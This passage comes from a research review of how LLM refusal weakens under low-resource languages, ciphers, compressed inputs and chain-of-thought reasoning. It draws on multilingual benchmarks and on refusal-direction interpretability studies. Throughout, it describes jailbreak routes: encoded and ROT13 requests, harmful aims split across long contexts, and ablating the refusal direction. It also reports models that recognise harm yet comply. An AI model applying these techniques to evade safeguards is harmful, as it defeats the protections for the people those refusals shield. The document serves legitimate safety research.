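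Zhang, Patel and colleagues checked whether Grok's results could be explained by a failure to understand the rarer languages. They classified only 2.2% of responses as incomprehension, and correcting for these changed the failure rates by less than a point. English still did 6 to 9 points worse than every low-resource language.

Over-refusal is harder to rule out. An automatic check rated 45 of the 315 MultiJail requests as benign or mostly harmless, including one about how to prevent credit card fraud, but the scoring counts refusing them as safe. A model that becomes more cautious about everything in Bengali would therefore look safer in Bengali. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, did over-refuse more outside English in the study that included Turkish. It refused unsafe prompts about equally often in every language, but its refusals of safe prompts rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and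 23.7% in the other languages. Its harm gap, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on matched harmless ones, therefore shrank even though its harmful-compliance rate looked stable. MultiJail has no matched harmless requests, so nobody can compute Grok's harm gap from the same data.

### Mistranslation and garbled answers

Translation errors can distort the results of a safety test. If a harmful request becomes harmless in translation, a helpful answer is not a safety failure, but a judge who compares the answer with the English original may score it as one. If the request becomes nonsense, the model may give a confused reply that counts as safe.

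MultiJail contains translation errors, although its creators described it as natively translated. Zhang, Patel and colleagues had native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rate 945 of its translations, and the raters found notable problems in 11%. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car".

Translation errors explain little of the overall pattern. The correlation between automatic measures of translation quality and the prompt-specific gap *τ* was about −0.10, so quality accounts for roughly 0.10², or 1%, of the variation. Quality matters much more for the outliers. The 50 requests with the most extreme gaps included six severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. The most striking examples from a multilingual test are therefore more likely than average to be translation errors.

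Good translations can also change how a request comes across. The native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated requests with extreme gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution or a phrasing that seemed less threatening in the other language. The sample is small, so cultural mismatch is only a plausible contributor.

Judges also need to understand the answers. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), an automatic judge scored 163 Igbo answers in the original and again in translation. Its verdict changed from safe to harmful for 31 answers and from harmful to safe for 14. This raised the measured share of harmful answers from 46.6% to 57.1%, even though the model's answers had not changed.

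As with ciphers, a model can appear safe because it doesn't understand a language. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), Aya 101's harmful-answer rate was 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, while GPT-4o mini's rose from 18% to 41%. The researchers caution against treating a drop like Aya's as a sign of safety without checking it against a second measure. A ranking based only on the change in harmful answers would place Aya well ahead, even if it had failed to understand the requests.

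Damage to the model itself can have the same effect. Knowledge editing makes small, targeted changes to a model's weights, and some researchers have used it to remove unsafe behaviour without full retraining. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, tested two editing methods on six models in nine languages. Edited models often produced output like "Car. Car. Car. Car", which safety classifiers count as safe. Dong and colleagues call this pseudo-detoxification. They found that stronger edits reduced measured toxicity but increased repetition. When they accounted for such output, editing worked only for some combinations of model, method and language.

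A difference in methods may explain why this seems to conflict with the 2024 toxicity result. Li, Yong and Bach trained on thousands of examples, which can suppress units that many languages share. Knowledge editing usually corrects one instance at a time, so it may change only how the model handles that instance in one language.

### From languages to artificial codes

The language results suggest that, as a rough rule, safety training carries over better when the model already represents the new text much as it represents English. Pretraining gives natural languages a large advantage over new codes. Latvian and English texts, for example, discuss the same people, products and dangers, share names and borrowed words, and are sometimes translations of each other. A model learns these connections before safety training begins. It starts with none of them for a new code, and any it learns come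 from far fewer examples.

English refusal training removed most of the 70B Llama's harmful compliance in six low-resource European languages. But when Li, Sovrano and colleagues added plaintext refusals to the training of Llama 3 8B, harmful compliance in their learned code barely changed. The models, requests and training methods all differ, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model which refuses in Latvian will also refuse in a cipher.

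In other ways, codes are easier to study than natural languages. Encoding a request exactly introduces no translation errors and loses no cultural references, and an experimenter can decode the answer exactly before judging it. The encoded text also usually keeps English word order and grammar. A safety gap between plain and encoded English is therefore easier to interpret than one between English and Igbo, provided that the model can read the code.

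Transliteration writes a language in another script. Like a simple cipher, it keeps the words and changes the characters, but pretraining covers some of it because many people write this way online. *Minionese*, a benchmark of 18 languages, found that the effect of transliteration on refusal depends on the script. Both the language and its script can therefore affect whether a model refuses.

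## Where the refusal signal is lost inside the model

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to work out what it means, recognise that it is harmful, trigger a refusal, and choose opening words that lead into one. An encoding could interfere with any of these steps, and the remedy depends on which one. If the model cannot recognise harm in an unfamiliar encoding, it needs to learn more about that encoding, but if it recognises the harm and answers anyway, it may only need a stronger link between recognition and refusal.

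Refusal rates alone cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The model keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. The vector at the end of the prompt is especially important because the model uses it to choose the first token of its answer. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The four steps are a simplification, since a network may carry out several at once.

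### The refusal direction

Let *h*(*x*) be the residual-stream vector for prompt *x* at a chosen layer and token. The refusal direction is the difference between two averages:

*r* = (mean of *h*(*x*) over harmful prompts) − (mean of *h*(*x*) over harmless prompts)

Dividing *r* by its own length gives a vector of length 1, written *r̂*. The projection of a prompt onto it measures how far the prompt lies along that direction:

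*s*(*x*) = *r̂* · *h*(*x*)

Each layer and token position gives a different candidate for *r*. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, follow a method that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024, and keep the candidate whose removal reduces refusal the most. Removing a direction means subtracting each vector's projection onto it, and adding it means moving each vector further along it:

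removal: *h* becomes *h* − *s* × *r̂*

addition: *h* becomes *h* + *α* × *r̂*, where *α* sets the strength

Removing the refusal direction makes a model answer harmful English requests that it would normally refuse, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. The direction therefore influences refusal as well as predicting it.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how an encoded request could keep its meaning and still escape refusal. Suppose that vectors have two coordinates instead of thousands, that harmful prompts in plaintext average (5, 5), and that harmless prompts on the same topic average (2, 1). Then

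*r* = (5, 5) − (2, 1) = (3, 4), its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and *r̂* = (0.6, 0.8)

Suppose also that the model refuses when the projection exceeds 5, and that it represents the topic along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to *r̂*.

| Toy request | Vector | Topic | Projection onto *r̂* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plaintext | (5, 5) | 1 | 7 | Refusal |
| Harmless, plaintext | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 | Answer |
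| Harmful, encoded | (3.2, 2.6) | 1 | 4 | Answer |
| Harmless, encoded | (0.2, −1.4) | 1 | −1 | Answer |

The encoded harmful request has the same topic value as its plaintext version, 0.8 × 3.2 − 0.6 × 2.6 = 1, so the model can still answer it sensibly. But its projection is only 0.6 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 2.6 = 4, which is below the level that triggers refusal.

In this example the encoding lowers both projections by 3, so harmful and harmless requests are still 5 apart. A threshold of 1.5 would separate the encoded requests, and the model fails only because its threshold was set for plaintext. If the encoding instead moved both requests to a projection of 1, the model would behave the same way, but no threshold on this direction could separate them.

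### Fourteen languages and one direction

Wang and colleagues machine-translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages. They tested three models on 572 harmful requests per language. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the requests in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. Gemma 2 9B's compliance rose from 0.4% to 56.6%, and Qwen2.5 7B's from 9.6% to 74.0%.

The refusal direction carried over well between languages. When the researchers removed the direction they had computed from English prompts, harmful compliance rose substantially in every language. Removing a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts usually raised compliance to around 90% or more in all the languages. Adding the English direction lowered Gemma's compliance to zero in most languages, though only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. The directions from different languages were nearly parallel, which explains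 why they were interchangeable.

Before computing each language's refusal direction, Wang and colleagues dropped the harmful prompts that the model seemed inclined to answer. Their finding that the directions are parallel therefore applies mainly to requests the model already tends to refuse, and less to the harmful requests it answers.

If the models have a common refusal direction, why do they comply so often in Yoruba? Wang and colleagues blame weaker separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. They measure it with the silhouette score, which is high when each group is compact and far from the other. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

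| Language | Harmful compliance | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.496 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.218 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.241 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.227 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.317 |

English has the best separation, but the separation score does not explain the differences in compliance among the other languages. Yoruba scores higher than German, yet the model complied more than 20 times as often in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group, which raises the score even though the group is poorly separated from the harmless prompts. Their plots support the link between separation and refusal better than the score does, since the harmful requests that the model answered lie between the refused ones and the harmless ones. When they shifted the answered requests by the average difference between the refused and answered harmful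 requests, the model refused nearly all of them.

### Where the model hardly refuses at all

Yoruba was the only one of the 14 languages in which all three models complied with most harmful requests. In October 2026, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5 14B, which complied with 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

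The results for Belarusian were much like those for the better-protected languages. Its refusal direction was close to the English one, and adding the English direction cut compliance to about 1%. In Bashkir and Tajik, adding it reduced compliance only to 41% and 43%. A stronger signal along the English direction was evidently not enough to make the model refuse reliably in those two languages.

The directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik prompts barely worked at all. Removing a useful refusal direction should raise compliance, but a language that starts at 92% leaves little room for a rise. The study therefore measures the share of the remaining room that an intervention uses up:

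Δ = (*c*(after) − *c*(before)) / (1 − *c*(before))

Removing the English direction raised compliance in Tajik from 92.0% to 99.1%, so Δ = 0.071/0.080, or about 0.89. Removing the direction computed from Tajik left compliance at 92.0%, so Δ = 0. The Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one at the layer the study used to compare them, but the two matched better in later layers, so part of the signal may appear at a different depth.

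These failures do not show that the model has a separate refusal mechanism for Bashkir or Tajik. If it rarely refuses in a language, prompts in that language contain little refusal signal to average, so the resulting direction will mostly reflect something else. The English direction still controlled most of the few refusals in Tajik. Anyone studying a new cipher will probably face the same difficulty and learn more from a direction computed in plaintext.

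Separation also followed compliance more closely here than in the earlier study. The silhouette score was 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.085 in Yoruba, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir. This supports the idea that the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests less clearly in the languages where it refuses least. However, the result comes from one model and relies on machine translations. The researcher checked the Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik translations by relying on knowledge of the related languages Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

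### Recognising harm without acting on it

The "refusal direction" could represent either refusal or harmfulness. It is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and the harmful prompts also tend to make the model refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by studying harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

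The online summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that activations at the last token of the user's request group by whether the request is harmful. A few tokens later, after the formatting markers that end the user's turn, they group by whether the model will refuse. At that point, activations for harmful requests that the model accepts group with those for accepted harmless requests. Leaving out the markers makes a model refuse far less often, which suggests that refusal often forms while the model processes them.

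Zhao and colleagues also computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and compared it with the refusal direction. Adding either one to a harmless request can make the model refuse. To tell their effects apart, the researchers added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model normally answers with "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", so the model now treated the request as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

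The result for the harmfulness direction is more informative than the one for the refusal direction. "No" is the correct judgement about a harmless request, but it is also a typical refusal word, so the refusal direction could produce it regardless of the model's judgement. When a reader raised a similar point, the researchers replied that the refusal direction mostly encodes a signal to output refusal words.

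If harmfulness and refusal are separate, a model that answers a harmful request in an unfamiliar form may not have recognised the harm, or may have recognised it without acting on it. The second case occurs in ordinary text. *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that vary how much computation they spend on each token, found that 62 of 200 harmful prompts already registered as dangerous at layer 20 but still received a harmful answer. Similarly, Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models refused less but still distinguished harmful from harmless requests internally.

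The best evidence for this diagnosis in natural languages comes from Aziz, Hanif and Koto's *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026). They extended Wang and colleagues' data to 23 languages and tested versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of online text and 43.9% in languages with little. They then computed a single direction from ten well-resourced languages and ranked prompts in the others by their projections onto it. In most languages, a harmful prompt ranked above a harmless one more than 85% of the time, even where the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful prompts.

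Harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower projections overall, like the encoded request in the toy example. Adding the direction restored many refusals, but it had to be added more strongly than in English or French. Aziz and colleagues then built a correction that uses a small classifier to label prompts as harmful or harmless from their activations. The method adds the direction for harmful prompts and removes it for harmless ones. They set the classifier's threshold for each language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. In six low-resource languages, the average harm gap rose from 34 to 54.5 percentage points, and scores on general knowledge questions barely changed.

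In some of the remaining failures the harm was not recognized, and in others it was recognized but the model still answered. For Gemma, the classifier had missed the harm in 94% of the harmful requests that the corrected model still answered. For Qwen, the classifier had flagged the harm in 68% of such requests, and the model answered even though the method had added the refusal signal. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two kinds. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its evidence, which rules out a missing representation of harm as the explanation for many of the failures, but not for the rest.

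The title is also awkward because Aziz and colleagues compute their "harmfulness direction" at the final token, using the same formula that Wang and colleagues use for the refusal direction. According to Zhao and colleagues, activations at that token mostly reflect whether the model will refuse. Aziz and colleagues may therefore have measured a refusal signal that was too weak to make the model refuse, rather than the model's recognition of harm.

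*Minionese* trained separate probes for harmfulness in each of 18 languages and found more mixed results. In Turkish, Indonesian and Hindi, the probes still worked well even where the models often complied, which suggests that the harm signal was present but did not cross the threshold for refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes approached chance accuracy in the later layers, so the harm signal seemed to have collapsed.

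Aziz and colleagues, by contrast, could still separate harmful from harmless prompts in Yoruba, in two of the same models. One likely reason is that their harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, which differ from requests about crime in topic as well as harm. *Minionese* paired each harmful request with a harmless one of similar wording and length. If a model represents only the general topic of a Yoruba prompt, harmful and harmless prompts could be separable in Aziz and colleagues' test but not in *Minionese*. The studies also looked at different layers, so a direct comparison would need the same prompts and layers.

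*Minionese* also measured the angle between the harmfulness direction in English and the one in each other language. The angle was 40 to 65 degrees for languages such as Spanish, and close to 90 degrees for the least-resourced languages. These angles are hard to interpret, because two random vectors with thousands of coordinates are usually almost at right angles, and many different directions can fit a probe's few hundred training prompts equally well.

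*Minionese* claims that transliterating a language such as Korean into Latin letters destroys the harm signal before it can reach the refusal mechanism. This is the paper's most relevant claim for encodings, but it is still a conjecture because the probe results and angles in the paper are for ordinary translations.

### Requests compressed into vectors

In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) tested chat models that received a harmful request only in compressed form. A separate network, the encoder, turned the whole request into a short series of vectors. Developers train such encoders to preserve a text's content but do not reward them for preserving refusal. The experiment is a stress test, because systems in practice usually compress a long document and leave the user's question as text.

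Nguyen and Lin tested two kinds of encoder. An in-context autoencoder (ICAE) always produces the same number of vectors, while an ARC-Encoder produces more for longer texts. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused, first as text and then in compressed form.

| Model and encoder | Nguyen and Lin's own requests | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC | 96.15 → 36.54 | 93.46 → 70.19 | 84.0 → 47.5 |
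| Mistral 7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.82 → 10.9 | 62.69 → 20.38 | 57.5 → 16.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, ICAE | 97.44 → 85.9 | 99.62 → 90.96 | 99.0 → 77.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, ARC | 20.51 → 8.97 | 42.88 → 31.54 | 28.5 → 23.5 |

The refusal rate fell in every comparison, but by very different amounts. Even with the same Llama 3.1 model and encoder, it fell 60 points on one set of requests and 23 on another. The automatic judge classified replies only as refusals or non-refusals, so a confused reply would also count towards the fall.

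Nguyen and Lin trained a probe at each layer of Llama 2 and Mistral v0.2, the two models with ICAE encoders, to predict refusal from the activations of uncompressed prompts. They used each probe's weights as the refusal direction. Harmful requests that the models refused as text had strongly positive projections onto this direction. After compression, their average projection became negative, as it was for requests that the models answered.

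Llama 2's projections collapsed too, yet it still refused 85.9% of the compressed requests, so the collapse may not be direct evidence that compression removes the refusal signal. A probe trained on ordinary text evidently did not predict refusal well on compressed input. Perhaps compression shifts all activations, including those for harmless requests, and the collapse partly reflects this general shift. The same problem could affect any plaintext probe applied to a cipher.

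Nguyen and Lin's correction, memory steering, provides better evidence that the refusal mechanism still works. They compressed each training prompt twice, once as written and once with a short note that it broke the safety guidelines. The average difference between the two versions, Δ, shows how the compressed vectors change when there is an explicit reason to refuse. They then adjusted each vector *m* before the model received it:

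*m* becomes *m* + *α* × *p* × Δ

Here *α* sets the strength of the correction, and *p* is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the vector encodes harmful content. At *α* = 2, Mistral refused 81.15% of AdvBench requests, compared with 20.38% without the correction and 62.69% when given them as text. On HarmBench, its refusal rate returned to the uncompressed level of 57.5%. Refusals of harmless requests stayed near zero, but without *p* they rose considerably, especially in Llama 2.

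The classifier could tell harmful from harmless content in the compressed vectors, so information about harm had survived in some form. This suggests that the chat model failed to act on it. However, the chat model may not recognise harm that a classifier can detect, and adding a signal that resembles an instruction to refuse could work whether the model fails to recognise harm or recognises it and fails to act. Nguyen and Lin did not test memory steering on Llama 3.1, because the method needs a fixed number of vectors.

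### Several directions, one dial

All these measurements assume that refusal lies along a single direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They computed separate directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including declining a request because it is unsafe, beyond the model's abilities, or too vague to answer. The cosine similarity between two directions (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) was typically only 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles.

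Yet adding any of these directions had almost the same effect on how often the model refused, for both harmful and harmless prompts. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of refusal, such as citing a policy or asking for clarification. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of internal features shared by all kinds of refusal, plus others specific to each kind. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but models still declined about 30% to 50% of the vague or impossible requests.

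Given this objection, researchers can still use the single direction to turn refusal up or down, but they can rely on it less to measure refusal. Suppose a model responds to a cipher by asking what the message means. Its activations might have a low projection onto the safety direction and a high one onto the direction for vague requests. A researcher who measured only the safety direction would conclude that the model was about to comply.

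Researchers can also locate refusal by studying weights instead of activations. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied parts of a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training and counted the resulting refusals. In one pair of models, copying the feed-forward parts of all layers produced 19, 17 and 27 refusals on three sets of 30 harmful prompts. Copying the attention parts, which move information between tokens, produced 5, 2 and 10. Feed-forward parts hold most of a layer's weights, so some of this difference is unsurprising. But when the researchers copied feed-forward parts one group of layers at a time, always choosing the most useful group next, they chose layers 8 to 11 first in all six searches across two pairs of models.

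This suggests another way a code could weaken refusal. In Li and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3 8B, plaintext probes could not detect harm in coded requests in the first eight layers, and detected it reasonably well only in layers 16 to 20. If the weights that trigger refusal are mostly in layers 8 to 11, the harm signal may form too late for those weights to act on it. No one has tested this, and Zong and colleagues studied different models and used only plaintext.

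### The first words of the answer

Even a strong refusal signal has to produce a refusal in words, and the first few tokens matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues' measure of refusal, which they used to select the direction, considers only the first token. If *P* is the total probability of tokens that typically begin a refusal, such as "Sorry" or "I", the score is

refusal score = log *P* − log(1 − *P*)

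The score is positive when a refusal is more likely than not. Refusals begin differently in each language, so Wang and colleagues compiled a separate list of opening tokens for each. A model's early words also limit what it can do later. *HARC* (2026) found that a strong refusal signal sometimes appears only after the model has started answering, too late to redirect the answer.

An encoded answer lacks these familiar openings, which may weaken refusal even when the model fully recognises the harm. In the three-letter shift, "Sorry" becomes "Vruub". The refusal direction might still raise the probability of "Sorry", but safety training has not taught the model to begin with "Vruub".

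Some evidence counts against a strong version of this hypothesis. Claude 4 Sonnet often refused in Li and colleagues' code, and GPT-5.3 Instant often switched to English to refuse, so neither the code nor the instruction to use it always prevents a refusal. Qwen's failures in Aziz and colleagues' study show that a model can answer despite an added refusal signal, but those answers were not in code and the cause is unknown.

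The clearest test would use harmful requests in English and ask for answers in code, so that the model would have no difficulty recognising the harm. If its projection onto the refusal direction stayed as high as usual but it refused less often, the loss would have to come after the refusal signal. Wei and colleagues tried this in 2023, but they could not measure the models' activations. A new test would also need its own list of opening tokens for detecting refusals, because a score based on English words would count a refusal in code as an answer.

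### Why the diagnosis for ciphers is still open

No study found so far settles whether models fail to recognise harm in ciphers or recognise it but don't act on it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to answer this in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* but withdrew their result. They trained a probe to detect harm from four small models' activations on plaintext prompts, then applied it to prompts in which they had replaced Latin letters with Cyrillic look-alikes. The probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, which seemed to show that the models still recognised the harm.

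The encoded prompts, however, were versions of the same prompts that the probe had trained on. If a model can decode a request, its activations resemble those for the plaintext version, so the probe could succeed by recognising individual requests. When Zhang and colleagues tested the probe on encoded requests it had not trained on, its score fell to between 0.62 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. For every model, the probe scored lower on these than on new plaintext requests. The encoding may therefore damage the representation of harm, but Zhang and colleagues did not conclude this because they had only 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

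They also found that a probe can detect a difference unrelated to harm. The harmful prompts were slightly longer, and length alone gave a score of 0.65. In another check, their probe passed a standard significance test on 14 of 15 encodings, but only two remained when they required it to do better than on encodings the models could not read at all.

Li and colleagues' results point to a mixture of the two diagnoses, since their plaintext probes detected a harm signal in the learned code that was weaker but still present. This is informative only if the probes were not trained on plaintext versions of the same requests. Copying plaintext activations into the model restored refusal, but that would be expected under either diagnosis.

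A better experiment would add only the harmfulness direction, at the end of the encoded request, and compare its effects on harmful requests and similarly worded harmless ones. If adding a small amount restored refusal only for the harmful requests, the model must already have been distinguishing them, and changing the refusal threshold might be enough. If harmful and harmless requests needed the same amount, the model would have to learn to recognise harm in encoded text.

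## Whether reasoning before the answer restores refusal

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. It can use those steps to translate an encoded request into ordinary language and judge whether it is harmful before answering or refusing. This could work even for a model that has learned only the narrow rule "refuse what is harmful and looks familiar", because the decoded request resembles the safety training data.

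Reasoning before the answer can restore refusal only if the model writes out the decoded request and treats harm it finds in its own reasoning as it would treat harm stated by a user. Several studies from 2026 suggest that models often fail to meet the second condition.

### OpenAI's ROT13 example

*Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives an example from o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. A user asked in ROT13 how to take untraceable payments for an adult website without the police finding out. The prompt also included instructions in plain English to complete the request without printing the decoded text.

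In its chain of thought, o1 converted the letters and wrote out the whole question in English. It noted that running such a website might be legal, but that hiding from the police suggested otherwise. It then reviewed the relevant content policy, concluded that the user was trying to get around it, and refused in one sentence. The instruction not to print the decoded text made no difference, because o1 had already decoded it in its reasoning.

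OpenAI chose this example, and the conditions favoured refusal. ROT13 is one of the ciphers models know best, and only the request was encoded, so o1 could refuse in ordinary English. In its chain of thought, o1 also treats the encoding itself as a sign of bad intent. A model that refuses for that reason might also refuse a harmless ROT13 question with the same instructions around it, which would make its harm gap in ROT13 small. A single harmful example can't show how much of the refusal came from the decoded content.

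### Training a model to reason about its policy

This behaviour comes from deliberative alignment, a training method that teaches the model the text of its safety rules. OpenAI blamed earlier safety failures partly on models having to respond instantly and partly on their having to infer the rules from labelled examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback and Anthropic's Constitutional AI use written rules, if at all, only to produce those labels.

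OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, without any safety data. For each safety-related prompt *x*, it puts the relevant policy text in front of the prompt and has a model generate a chain of thought *c* and an answer *y*:

(*c*, *y*) is drawn from P(*c*, *y* | policy, *x*)

A reward model that can read the policy filters out poor examples. OpenAI then removes the policy text and fine-tunes the model to produce the same reasoning and answer without it, which means increasing

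log P(*c*, *y* | *x*)

The reasoning refers to rules that are no longer in the prompt, so the model has to learn the rules to reproduce the reasoning. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the model to use its chain of thought well, with scores from the same reward model.

OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at refusing adversarial prompts without refusing more harmless ones. It also reported strong generalisation to safety scenarios unlike those in training, but its announcement gives no separate figures for encoded or non-English prompts. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* likewise finds that training models to reason from written guidelines helps them refuse unfamiliar adversarial prompts, while ordinary refusal training makes them rely on superficial shortcuts. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that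 the adversarial prompts in o1's tests were designed for models without such training, so o1's scores might not last.

These results are now two years old, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still credits reasoning with helping models follow policies and resist attempts to bypass them. Its tests of adversarial prompts cover biology, violence and cybersecurity, and half the prompts come from an attacking model that OpenAI did not use to generate training data. Astra had high refusal rates, which is some evidence of generalisation, but the description doesn't include the number of encoded prompts.

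OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the company's cybersecurity prompts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Both models reason before they answer, so reasoning alone can't explain the difference. OpenAI attributes it to new training techniques for robustness.

### Whether the decision comes before the reasoning

In the o1 example, the chain of thought appears to lead to the refusal. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) give reasons to doubt that reasoning leads to refusal even when it appears to. They studied four open reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B) on 2,500 harmful prompts and several thousand harmless ones.

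They trained a probe on each model's activations at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. The probe ranked a refusal above a compliant answer 84% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. The first word itself predicted almost nothing. The signal in the activations was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end. Whether a model would refuse was apparently mostly determined before it wrote any reasoning.

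In another test, they cut chains of thought short and generated eight final answers from each shortened version. If *q* is the share of these answers that refuse, their measure of how open the decision still is, averaged over the chains, is

continuation variance = E[4*q*(1 − *q*)]

This measure is 0 if all eight answers agree and would average 0.875 if each answer were a fair coin toss. It was already below 0.2 for every model after 20% of the reasoning. A value of 0.2 would result if about 95% of the answers from each chain went the same way.

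Turning reasoning on changed the majority decision for at most 30% of prompts, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Three models became more compliant with both kinds, and GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse both. Many chains of thought contained a sentence leaning towards refusal followed by one leaning towards an answer, or the reverse. But in about 74% of these cases the outcome was already settled, with at least 95% of sampled answers on the same side.

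Ri and colleagues note that predictability alone isn't a fault. Many prompts are plainly harmful or harmless, and a model can judge them without long reasoning. But if a model can decode an encoded request only letter by letter, most of the request's meaning becomes available only during the reasoning. A decision made at the end of the prompt, before the reasoning, would have to rely on the code's appearance and the unencoded instructions around it.

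The model might not settle on answering or refusing until the decoded sentence appears, in which case the reasoning would affect the decision. Or it might commit to answering because the instructions look harmless, and continue even after decoding the request. Measuring continuation variance just before and just after the decoded sentence would distinguish these cases. If variance were high before the sentence and low after it, that would show that decoding settles the decision. If variance were already low before the sentence and most answers complied, that would show that the harm is decoded too late to change the decision.

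*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) finds that generating a chain of thought can suppress a model's safety behaviour, and trains the model to recognise risk before it starts reasoning. This is sensible for plaintext, but when the model can read a code only by reasoning, it has to make the safety decision before it knows what the user has asked.

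Reasoning can also weaken a refusal the model would otherwise have given. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) found that after harmless training on maths or programming, reasoning models sometimes invent innocent assumptions about the user and then fulfil a harmful request. In its chain of thought, o1 considered that the website might be legal, which could have led it to comply in the same way. Decoding the request correctly would not have prevented this kind of error.

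### Harmful aims that a model works out for itself

When a model decodes a request, the plain-language version appears in the model's reasoning rather than in the user's message. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) studied a related situation in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They split each of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench into pieces that did not reveal the aim on their own, then asked 15 models a neutral question that required combining the pieces. In a control condition, the complete request appeared in one place. The table shows the average percentage of safe outcomes by the amount of text surrounding the pieces.

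| How the aim appears | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 100 | 96 | 95 |
| Two pieces to combine | 60 | 46 | 45 |
| Three pieces in sequence | 54 | 43 | 41 |
| Four pieces with an unstated link | 52 | 40 | 40 |

Refusal drops most when the model has to infer the harmful aim at all, even with no added text. More complicated inference makes only a modest further difference. A reply counts as a failure only if an automatic judge gives it the maximum score for fulfilling the harmful aim. Vague or partial answers therefore don't count, and the true refusal rates may be lower.

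Models that failed to understand the requests would comply with harmful ones less often here, so misunderstanding can't explain these results. Fu and colleagues also split harmless aims in the same way, and the models reconstructed them accurately. Where the pieces appeared in the text made little difference. The models could evidently work out what they were helping with, and they often helped anyway.

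Reasoning models were not always safe. With no added text, GPT-5.2 scored between 76% and 92% on the three kinds of inference, but Gemini 3 Pro scored only 28% to 48%. GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model that does not reason before answering, scored 32% to 34%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 74% to 84% without added text and 42% to 58% with 64,000 tokens of added text. GPT-5.2's relative strength fits *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), which found it the most consistent of the models compared, although every model became much less safe on adversarial prompts.

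When Fu and colleagues increased the reasoning effort, models refused more often, especially with long texts and more complicated inference. The chains of thought suggest that this was partly because the models recognised harmful intent more often. Some harmful answers remained, and the extra reasoning required more computation. Ri and colleagues' results were less favourable to reasoning, but the two findings are compatible, because a model can't decide early about an aim it hasn't yet worked out, so extra reasoning can help more.

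An enciphered request probably falls between the control condition and the split requests. Decoding it produces one complete, explicit sentence, as in the control, whereas a model that combines scattered pieces may never write out the whole aim in one place. But the model writes the decoded sentence itself, and safety training may have included few examples of refusing because of the model's own output. The drop from 100% to between 52% and 60% is therefore a reason to worry about encoded requests, but a poor estimate of how often models would answer them.

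### Safe on one attempt and unsafe on the next

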